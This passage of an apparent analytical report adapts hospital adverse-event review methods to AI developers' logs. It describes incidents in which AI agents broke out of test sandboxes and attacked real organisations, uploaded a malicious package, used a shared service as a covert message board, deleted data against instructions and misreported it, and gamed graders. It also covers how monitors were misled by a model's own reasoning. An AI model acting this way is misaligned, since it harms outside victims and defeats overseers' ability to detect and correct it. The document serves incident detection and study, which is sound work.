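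For 2,000 records the ceiling is 0.15 percent, or 1,470 events among the 980,000 unflagged records. The capture rate could therefore still be as low as 150 ÷ 2,470, or 6 percent, even though reviewers found no events in the unflagged records they read. To show that the unflagged records held fewer than 100 events, reviewers would have to read 29,400 of them without finding an event. The rule allows a 5 percent chance that the true figure is above the ceiling, compared with 2.5 percent for the upper end of the earlier range. At 2.5 percent, the ceiling would be about 1,800 events.

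Drug researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller that might harm the liver. If none had a liver event, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 liver events in a group that size regardless of the drug, so they also recruited a comparison group of patients who had not received it.

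The figure is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. If a drug injures one patient in a million and nobody is injured in a trial of 300 people, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* discusses how this can make a side effect that no trial observed look more common than it is. Regulators still prefer the rule to a rate based on voluntary reports.

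A ceiling also assumes that reviewers recognise every event in the records they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers notice only half the events, the ceiling doubles, here from 1,470 events to 2,940. Clustering also weakens the rule, since 2,000 records from 200 patients may provide little more information than 200 independent records. The rule is a good approximation for samples above about 30.

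### Two lists of the same events

An organisation that has no random sample but does have two separate lists of events can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose automated monitors recorded 60 events last year, staff reported 30, and 18 events are on both lists. The monitors therefore caught 18 of the 30 events that staff reported, or 60 percent. If they caught 60 percent of all events, their 60 events came from a total of 100:

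total events = 60 × 30 ÷ 18 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 72 different events, which leaves 28 on neither. A shortcut is to multiply the number of events found only by monitors by the number found only by staff, then divide by the overlap: 42 × 12 ÷ 18 = 28.

When numbers are small, analysts often add one to each of the three counts and subtract one from the result, as in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*. This gives 98.5 here, with a 95 percent interval from about 76 to 121.

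Staff reported 30 of an estimated 100 events, a capture rate of 30 percent. Dividing the 18 events on both lists by the 60 on the monitors' list also gives 30 percent. The two calculations always agree because they are the same equation rearranged. Capture-recapture also estimates how many events nobody found, but it can't correct a misleading capture rate because both calculations depend on the same assumption.

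### Lists that favour obvious events

The assumption is independence, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely than any other event to be on the second. In practice some events are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose that there were really 150 events, of which 50 were obvious and 100 subtle:

| | True events | Found by monitors | Reported by staff | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
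| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 30 | 18 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as the previous example, so the formula still gives 100. But the true total is 150, so 78 events are on neither list, not 28, and staff reported 20 percent of events, not 30. When obvious events are more likely to be on both lists, the estimated total is too low and the capture rate is too high. An organisation that could sort its events into obvious and subtle beforehand would get the right total by estimating each group separately: 40 × 20 ÷ 16 = 50 obvious events, and 20 × 10 ÷ 2 = 100 subtle ones.

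Public health researchers often face this problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe or chronic cases, which makes official figures look more complete than they are. One list can also influence another. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, when the Norwegian police and labour inspectors learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears of it too and records it as work-related.

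Other faults push the estimate up. If staff don't report events they know a monitor has logged, the overlap shrinks. With nine shared events instead of 18, the estimate would be 200. The estimate also rises if analysts don't recognise that two differently worded entries describe one event, or if some of the monitors' entries are false alarms, which staff would never report. The lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of an event.

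Drug-safety researchers have applied the method to reports similar to a hospital's incident reports. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) estimated the number of kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French university hospital over six months. A search of discharge codes and patient records found 445. The national database of suspected drug reactions, which relies on reports from health professionals, held 36, and 27 injuries were in both. The estimated total was 593, with a confidence interval from 485 to 702, so both sources missed about 139 injuries. Health professionals reported 6.1 percent of the estimated total, even though French law requires them to report drug reactions.

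With only two sources, Rey and colleagues could not test independence statistically. They argued that the sources were independent because the hospital department that handles discharge codes does not usually report drug reactions. One list is therefore unlikely to have fed the other, but both could still be more likely to include the same patients. Over half of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18 percent of those found only by the record search. If the search was also better at finding severe injuries, which seems likely because it began with discharge codes, the true total is above 593 and the reporting rate is below 6.1 percent.

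Splitting the injuries into those that began in hospital and those that patients arrived with changed the total only slightly, from 593 to 601. Health professionals had reported 3.0 percent of the first group and 10.5 percent of the second. Rey and colleagues did not publish the overlap by severity, which would have been more revealing.

A third list can be used to check whether the other two are independent. Suppose a separate audit finds 40 events, of which 24 are on the monitors' list and 12 on the staff's. If those lists are independent, about seven of the audit's events (24 × 12 ÷ 40) should be on both. If 11 are, the lists probably tend to include the same events. Osmont et al. (2020), in *Hospital databases for the identification of adverse drug reactions*, used a third source this way, then estimated that nine French hospitals had 1,657 adverse drug reactions over two years. Discharge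 records had revealed 628 and the national database 115, with 43 in both.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, but its literature search found only one study that used three. Adding a list won't correct the estimate if that list also favours obvious events. When two lists clearly depend on each other, researchers can merge them and look for a more independent one. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two sets of official death records and compared the result with church records.

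The method gives no estimate when the lists share no events, because the formula then divides by zero. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five ways of finding harm with five Dutch general practitioners. The methods found 68 events, with no overlap. Some had little chance of overlapping, since one was a survey of patients and another a review of patients who had died. With so few events, the lack of overlap could mean that hundreds more existed, or only that each method picked up a different kind of event.

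When researchers suspect that their lists favour the same events but cannot measure by how much, they can treat the estimate as a minimum. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used a formula designed to give a lower bound, because the researchers expected doctors to test for and report mild whooping cough less often. By the same reasoning, the organisation with 60 events from monitors and 30 from staff could say that it had at least about 100 events and that staff reported at most about 30 percent of them. It would first have to check its matching and remove false alarms, because those errors inflate the total and could offset the underestimate.

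## Which AI records could be reviewed, and what could serve as triggers

Before an AI developer can use any of these formulas, someone has to decide what counts as a record, what to look for in it and who will read it. A transcript is the closest thing a developer has to a patient's chart. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI logs usually also contain timestamps, error codes and similar details. The logs of agents, which are AI systems that use tools in a loop to finish a task with little supervision, may also include file operations and network requests.

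Most other parts of a hospital review have a rough counterpart.

| Hospital review | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Closed patient chart | Transcript of a finished run |
| Discharge codes | Error codes, test scores and other metadata |
| Medication record and laboratory results | Tool-call and network logs |
| Nursing notes | The model's visible reasoning |
| Incident reports | Reports from employees, users and automated monitors |
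| Two nurses who read the chart | A reviewer model, then staff who read what it flags |
| Physician who makes the final decision | A senior reviewer who did not work on the model |
| Patient days | Agent-hours |

Nursing notes and visible reasoning are the weakest match, because a nurse writes about somebody else, while a model describes its own conduct in its reasoning.

Hospital reviewers read only closed records, so a developer following the same rule would read only runs that had ended. Dubois and colleagues also drop incomplete runs when they prepare transcripts for analysis. That makes sense for measuring how well a model performs, but it would be a mistake in a search for harm, because it would exclude any run that somebody stopped in alarm.

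A developer also needs a full list of its runs, as a hospital needs a full list of discharges. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The list was missing a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained another incident.

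### What developers keep, and who can read it

Evaluation transcripts are probably the easiest to review, because they rarely contain customers' data and the developer knows what each test allowed. The incident Anthropic found in August came from a January run, so those transcripts had been kept for more than six months. But outside companies build some of the tests, and confidentiality terms can limit who sees the results. Anthropic's agreement with METR deals with this by giving METR access to transcripts and letting employees share confidential information with it.

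Training transcripts are far more numerous. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The developer can read these without consulting customers, but it has to decide what would count as an event, because the model mostly acts on simulated systems. Anthropic estimates that in about 0.025 percent of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was fake. These acts harmed nobody because the website or application was in fact fake. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 4,000 randomly chosen episodes to find one example.

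Employees' own use matters more because their agents work on real systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document, gives the share of this internal traffic that Anthropic's automated monitors read after the fact:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent tools | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
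| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second filter removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. A monitor that selected 0.2 percent of whole runs would cover one run in 500. If it selected 0.2 percent of single responses instead, it would cover about four from a run of 2,000, probably without enough context to judge them. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents.

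Some internal use leaves no transcript. ai.rud.is describes a case in which Anthropic did not log an employee's use of an agent. The employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this.

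Customers' transcripts are the hardest records to use because they can contain private conversations and trade secrets, and because some business customers have terms under which the developer keeps nothing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. If a developer waited 30 days before a review, as hospitals do, the transcript could expire before the customer complained. The developer would therefore have to set aside its random sample early, and would need terms that allow this.

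Network and access logs record what happened independently of the model's description. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave access to models including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not generally released. Their conversations may have looked ordinary, but an access log could show that unauthorized people were using the key. Security teams usually hold these logs and have good reason to restrict them, because the logs also reveal employees' movements and the layout of internal systems.

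Support tickets and staff messages can reveal harm that a customer discovered days after a run ended. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes reporting mechanisms for external users and informal monitoring by employees, alongside automated checks of coding work. But tickets contain customers' details and messages contain opinions about colleagues, so searching them may require limits on who can read what. Employees who expect a search may also write less down, much as frightened hospital staff file fewer reports.

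Records can also disappear by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Anthropic's models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so no alert reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it still held, which was possible only because storing raw transcripts did not depend on the alert system. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

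### Runs, sessions and agent-hours

A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish, and is the closest equivalent of a hospital admission. A session is a period of use by one person and may include several runs. A deployment is a model or product in use at a particular place, and is a sensible unit for rare events such as the withdrawal of a release.

The choice of unit changes the rate, as it does in hospitals. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to ai.rud.is, models took 19 separate actions against real targets in ten of those runs. So 8 percent of runs had an event, and there were 16 events per 100 runs.

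Neither figure accounts for how long the runs lasted. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, yet a rate per run counts each of them the same as a request to correct a paragraph. A rate per agent-hour adjusts for length, but it also depends on the model's speed. If a faster model causes the same number of events per task and finishes in half the time, its hourly rate doubles, just as a hospital's rate per patient day rises when it shortens stays.

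Developers may instead count completions, meaning single responses from a model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. If the true rate were just under that limit and the cases were spread at random, about 18 percent of runs with 2,000 completions would include at least one. Runs of this length do occur. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had taken more than 1,800 actions before it first came across the real company it went on to attack.

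Bouke uses a finer unit, the attempt, and measures an agent's exposure by the number of attempts it may make. Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 1 percent chance of finishing the task properly and a 1 percent chance of acting outside its limits, and that either one ends the run. By Bouke's formula, about 9 percent of runs end outside the limits if the agent may make ten attempts, and 32 percent if it may make 50. A developer that raised the allowance from ten to 50 would more than triple the rate per run without changing the agent.

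Bouke also separates the chance that an agent tries something out of bounds from the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. A log therefore has to include blocked attempts. Without them, a developer might credit the model for a fall in successful break-outs when engineers had only closed a gap in the test environment. Blocked attempts resemble a hospital's harmless errors and should be counted separately, unless the developer's rules treat them as incidents. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, none published everything needed to estimate these chances, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure.

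### An illustrative trigger list

The triggers below are an invented illustration, modelled on the hospital list. Nobody has tested their accuracy as a set.

| Trigger | Where to look | What it may point to | When it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a public internet address during a sealed test | Network log | A gap in the test environment, or a break-out | The testers had allowed one site for software downloads |
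| Run stopped by a person | Run metadata | Somebody saw the agent doing damage | The person had mistyped the task |
| Permission refused, then retried by another route | Tool-call log | An agent working around a control | The refusal message suggested the other route |
| Agent started with permission checks off | Tool-call log | Actions that no control could stop | An engineer was using a disposable machine |
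| Large deletion of files, jobs or records | Tool-call log | Loss of somebody else's work | The user had asked for a clean-up |
| Credential revoked early | Access log | A leaked key, or an agent using one that it found | An employee had left |
| Release or training run rolled back | Release records | Dangerous behaviour that staff noticed late | The new version was slow |
| Refund after a complaint about an agent | Support tickets | Deleted data or a mistaken payment | The customer had made the mistake and the refund was a courtesy |
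| Unexplained gap in a log | Any log | A control that failed along with its own record | Planned maintenance |
| Alert closed as a false alarm | Monitoring queue | A reviewer's mistake | The alert really was false |

Internet contact is the trigger with the best evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet during tests and then broke into the real systems of three organisations. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it first looked for signs such as public web addresses. A web address can also appear because the model was reading a manual, so a successful connection in the network log would be a better trigger where that log exists.

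Rollbacks can lead reviewers to problems that nobody filed as incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please its graders without doing the work. The same account supports using closed alerts as a trigger. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

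Large deletions appear in several public cases. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In other cases the user may have wanted a large deletion, and a reviewer can usually check this by reading the instructions.

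A few triggers would be events by definition, like an infection acquired in hospital, provided the developer's rules list them as incidents:

- An agent gained access to a real outside system without permission.
- An agent deleted or altered live data against its instructions.
- A safety filter was off for traffic that it should have covered.
- An unauthorised person used a restricted model.
- Staff trained a model on its private reasoning by mistake.

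Anthropic works to avoid the last of these because it could teach a model to hide its thinking, and found that it had happened in a fraction of training runs. A computer can't search for most of these directly. Deciding whether an action lacked permission takes judgement, so a reviewer would usually find such a case by following a clue from the table. When someone's notes already record the finding, the reviewer checks whether it is also in the incident register.

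### How researchers read transcripts

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at government AI institutes, have published the fullest set of instructions, which begins with reading transcripts by hand. Researchers can draw transcripts at random or choose those most likely to be informative, such as runs that hit a limit, produced errors or succeeded suspiciously fast. Only the random sample can be used directly to estimate a rate. The five turns before and after an interesting moment may be more useful than the whole transcript. IHI has a similar rule that reviewers read only the pertinent parts of a chart.

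In their worked example, a model had scored unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and reading some transcripts suggested that it was refusing to do them. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed many that were worded differently. The researchers then wrote a scanner, which is a prompt that has a language model grade each transcript. This one used four categories, from full effort to persistent refusal.

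To check the scanner, they compared its grades with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. Its F1 score for deciding whether a refusal had occurred was 0.998. They then noticed that some models abandoned tasks by claiming the tasks were unsolvable, and they expanded the definition of refusal to include this. The F1 score had measured agreement with the earlier definition, which left out this behavior.

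Their advice for checking a scanner applies directly to a trigger review. People should label transcripts without seeing the scanner's grade, and read some that it did not flag. A new model needs a fresh check, even with the same prompt. Dubois and colleagues list the number of transcripts a check should include as an open question.

AI researchers can rerun an incident, whereas physicians have to infer the cause of an injury from the chart. Wang and colleagues rebuild reported incidents offline, along with a version that is the same except that it lacks the suspected cause. In their copy of the Replit incident, where tests shared a database with the live site, current models deleted the production rows in about half of the runs. The rows survived in all 15 runs that used a separate temporary database. These reruns are good evidence about causes in general, but they can't establish what a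 particular agent did on a particular day.

### Language models as reviewers

No developer could have people read millions of transcripts, so review at that scale depends on how well language models can do it. They do best when the question is concrete. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three models released in 2025 with the majority verdict of three people on 200 coding-agent runs. The models agreed strongly with people on whether an agent had read certain files, tampered with its environment or used up resources. They struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

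Telling the reviewer model what should have happened also helps. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), models graded agents against notes listing each task's goals, and kappa between model and human was 0.84 to 0.92, well above what hospital reviewers usually reach. However, the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates the result, and reviewers searching for unknown harm would have no such notes.

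A judge can be consistent without being accurate. The judges in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) agreed with themselves 98.2 percent of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. Either the judges or the benchmark could be wrong, since automatic scoring rules have errors too. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Chou, who found that models judging code quality agreed only moderately with one another and concluded that they are not interchangeable.

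A trigger that flags agents for reporting errors would penalise honesty. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a multi-agent system in which a judge model had counted errors against agents that were only reporting them. Three new judges, instructed to distinguish asserting an error from attributing it to someone else, agreed well on 10,992 items (kappa 0.763). Humans had not yet finished checking their labels, so the new judges may all be making the same mistake.

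Missed events are the more serious problem for counting. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model graded each test conversation, and people also read them all. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automated check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none.

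Across 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. Its grading form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not use the form and was triggered mainly when the agent crashed or failed to reply. Hospitals lose reports in a similar way when a nurse records an injury that the reporting system has no obvious place for.

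Other faults were hard to see from a single reply. In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and says to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last message may be polite, so to spot the danger a reviewer has to compare the allergy with items the customer chose several turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that the check missed more faults as the context it needed grew, and an agent's run can be hundreds of times longer than a coffee-order conversation.

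### When the reviewer believes the agent

A reviewer model may accept the reviewed model's explanation of its own conduct. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later ran the transcript through its offline monitor, which uses another Claude model, and the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions. It treated the rest as permitted because, according to the reasoning, nothing was real. When staff removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

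Always removing the reasoning would not solve the problem. In another incident, an unreleased research model attacked real systems, then realised what it had done and put this into words. Anthropic's monitor would have caught that case, but probably only because of the admission, as it flagged nothing in the actions alone. A reviewer model could read each sampled transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and send it to a person if either reading produced a flag. This would create more false alarms, but it would probably have caught both incidents.

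OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents may have the same weakness, because it reads the agents' reasoning as well as their tool use (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A reviewer model from the same company may be especially likely to judge the agent leniently, since Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. They recommend comparing the verdicts of several different models.

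People can make this mistake as well. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that account and said it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by having a program inspect the system after each run to decide whether harm occurred. They do this because agents misreport their actions, as the Replit agent did. To find out whether an agent deleted a database, the program checks whether the rows are still there. A developer could do the same for past runs only if it had saved the state of the affected systems, which transcripts do not include.

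## What AI developers found when they searched their own logs

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real companies' systems without anyone noticing.

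The searches developers ran that summer had the same two stages as a hospital review. But the developers wanted to find every serious case so they could warn the victims, and they searched whole collections of records instead of drawing random samples. Such a search covers only the collection the developer chose and the kind of event the screen is designed to detect.

### Anthropic's first search

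On July 23, Anthropic began its review with 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, so any sign of a connection was suspicious. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it notified the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, along with Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

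The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines had live internet connections. Two of the victims had detected nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its findings on July 30. PyPI's security systems caught part of one incident by removing the package within about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI's staff what had caused it.

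In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in the transcripts that its first search had missed. No reviewer had read the run, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. Anthropic reports that it recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and also broke into a machine belonging to an outside organisation. A trigger for repeated attempts to quit would have flagged this run even without evidence of internet access.

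The first search found three of the four incidents now known, and six of the seven runs. These shares don't measure the search's sensitivity, because the totals include only what Anthropic's own searches found. The 90 percent figure for the Global Trigger Tool has the same weakness.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked the rest afterwards, with automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts. A sample could easily have missed all seven runs. A random tenth of the transcripts would have had about a 52 percent chance of including at least one of the seven, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

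Anthropic could not simply have used the filters on its public models as triggers, because any test that asked a model to carry out an attack would have set them off. When Anthropic tried the filters on the three July incidents, they fired in every case, but in response to the instructions, which asked for an attack. Another classifier, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, would have stopped 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

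Rereading the transcripts also changed the account of what had happened. In July, Anthropic wrote that the four Opus 4.7 runs had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its September analysis adds that the model deleted a user's account in one of those runs. In July, Anthropic also credited the research model with stopping when it realised its target was real. When researchers later replayed that part of the run, the model carried on attacking in most of the replays. A hospital team settles the severity of an event before recording it, but Anthropic had chosen to publish quickly.

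### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. An initial screen for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

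| | First search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Flagged by the first screen | No figure published | 9.2 million (1.9%) |
| Incidents found | 3 | 4, including the original 3 |
| Runs with an incident | 6 | 7 |
| Runs with an incident, as a share of records | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |
| Runs with an incident, as a share of flagged records | Unknown | 1 in 1.3 million |

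The last row is roughly the first screen's positive predictive value for incidents this severe. In hospital studies, 17 to 30 percent of triggers pointed to an adverse event. Anthropic's screen did far worse because web addresses are common in harmless transcripts, but a low value matters less when a model does the second reading. People would have needed about 1,500 working years to read 9.2 million transcripts at 20 minutes each, the limit for a hospital chart.

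Anthropic describes a search with two stages, the screen and Claude's review, and mentions no random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the screen did not flag. Without such a sample, nobody can calculate the screen's sensitivity, and the four incidents found are a minimum. If only one unflagged transcript in 100 million contained a similar incident, there would be about five more, and ruling that out by random sampling would require reading about 300 million transcripts. Claude could also have wrongly cleared some of the flagged transcripts, since reviewer models miss events too, and Anthropic mentions no sample of the cleared transcripts either.

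How much this matters depends on the kind of event. A model can hardly attack a company over the internet without an address appearing in its transcript, so the screen probably missed few incidents like the four. But it was a poor way to find other kinds of incident. For example, the agent that deleted a large number of jobs on Anthropic's own computing cluster did not need a public address.

Finding the same four incidents again is also limited evidence that there were no others. For lists of three and four incidents with three in common, capture-recapture estimates a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none remained. But the method assumes that the lists are independent, and these were not. Anthropic designed the wider search after studying the original incidents, and looked for the same sign in records that overlapped with the earlier ones.

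The phrase "similar or worse severity" leaves out milder events, which were the majority in Classen and colleagues' hospital study. Anthropic did look for lesser problems when it ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. It reports no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to reach outside systems it was not supposed to. It did find that models had made use of various faults in how staff had set up the sandboxes. None of these cases harmed systems outside the sandbox, so they resemble a hospital's harmless errors. Anthropic does not give a count of them.

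Anthropic had known of none of the four incidents before it searched, so its capture rate for them was zero. This is weak evidence about its usual capture rate, because four is a small sample. An organisation that noticed half of all such incidents would still miss four independent ones one time in 16. These four weren't independent, since they all happened in tests that Irregular had built and in which somebody had left internet access open by mistake. A proper check of the network settings might have prevented all four.

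### A sample of training episodes

Anthropic came closer to the hospital method when it searched its training records for the causes of the incidents. To estimate how often models in training had excused bad behaviour by calling their surroundings fake, researchers sampled episodes from groups of related tasks, had a model grade them, and weighted the results by the total number of episodes in each group. This is the same calculation used for flagged and unflagged records, and it produces a rate with a margin of error.

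For certain tasks that involve using a computer or website, Anthropic puts the rate at 0.65 percent of episodes early in Mythos 5's training and 0.14 percent late in training. The rate late in training for the newer Mythos 5.1 was 0.022 percent. A separate search was for milder cases of a model arguing its way around a rule, for instance by deciding that the tests would not check for a forbidden shortcut. It flagged 1.7 to 4.1 percent of episodes, depending on the model and stage of training.

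Anthropic warns that its staff could not check all the graders' verdicts by hand, and it has more confidence in comparisons than in any single rate. Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one training run, because Anthropic changes the mix of training tasks from model to model.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Staff at OpenAI had noticed several warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion, but they did not put them together. The trouble centred on Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the isolated computers on which agents worked. Agents that were supposed to work alone used it to leave notes for one another, and later to reach the internet. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

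- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
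- On July 5, after agents had overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. As with the pressure ulcer in the skin-wound log, a colleague had information that the people responsible for safety lacked.

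OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Hugging Face while investigating an alert about something else. Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. On July 17, a day after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which were not involved in the intrusion. Responders investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

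OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the monitors covered many of the company's main training runs and a significant majority of its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

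OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used lessons from the investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident.

### OpenAI's search of past runs

OpenAI then used improved monitors to search the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and test runs. It published trends, but not how many runs the monitors flagged or how many events people confirmed, so its yield can't be compared with Anthropic's. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kind,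 such as sharing data, rose sharply.

The search also found a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on April 20, about five weeks before the internal team noticed anything. It is the earliest such file that OpenAI can confirm from this year. On May 26, agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that the site's users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

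One of its findings would make a good trigger. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The January incident at Anthropic also began with a task that had become impossible. A developer with limited time for reading transcripts could start with tasks that no model has completed.

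Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI mentioned less serious break-ins alongside the main one. In a July 28 update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. It also said agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during that incident, and "a few" accounts in other tests. No rate can be calculated from this, because the review was still under way and OpenAI gave no exact number.

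### Hugging Face's own logs

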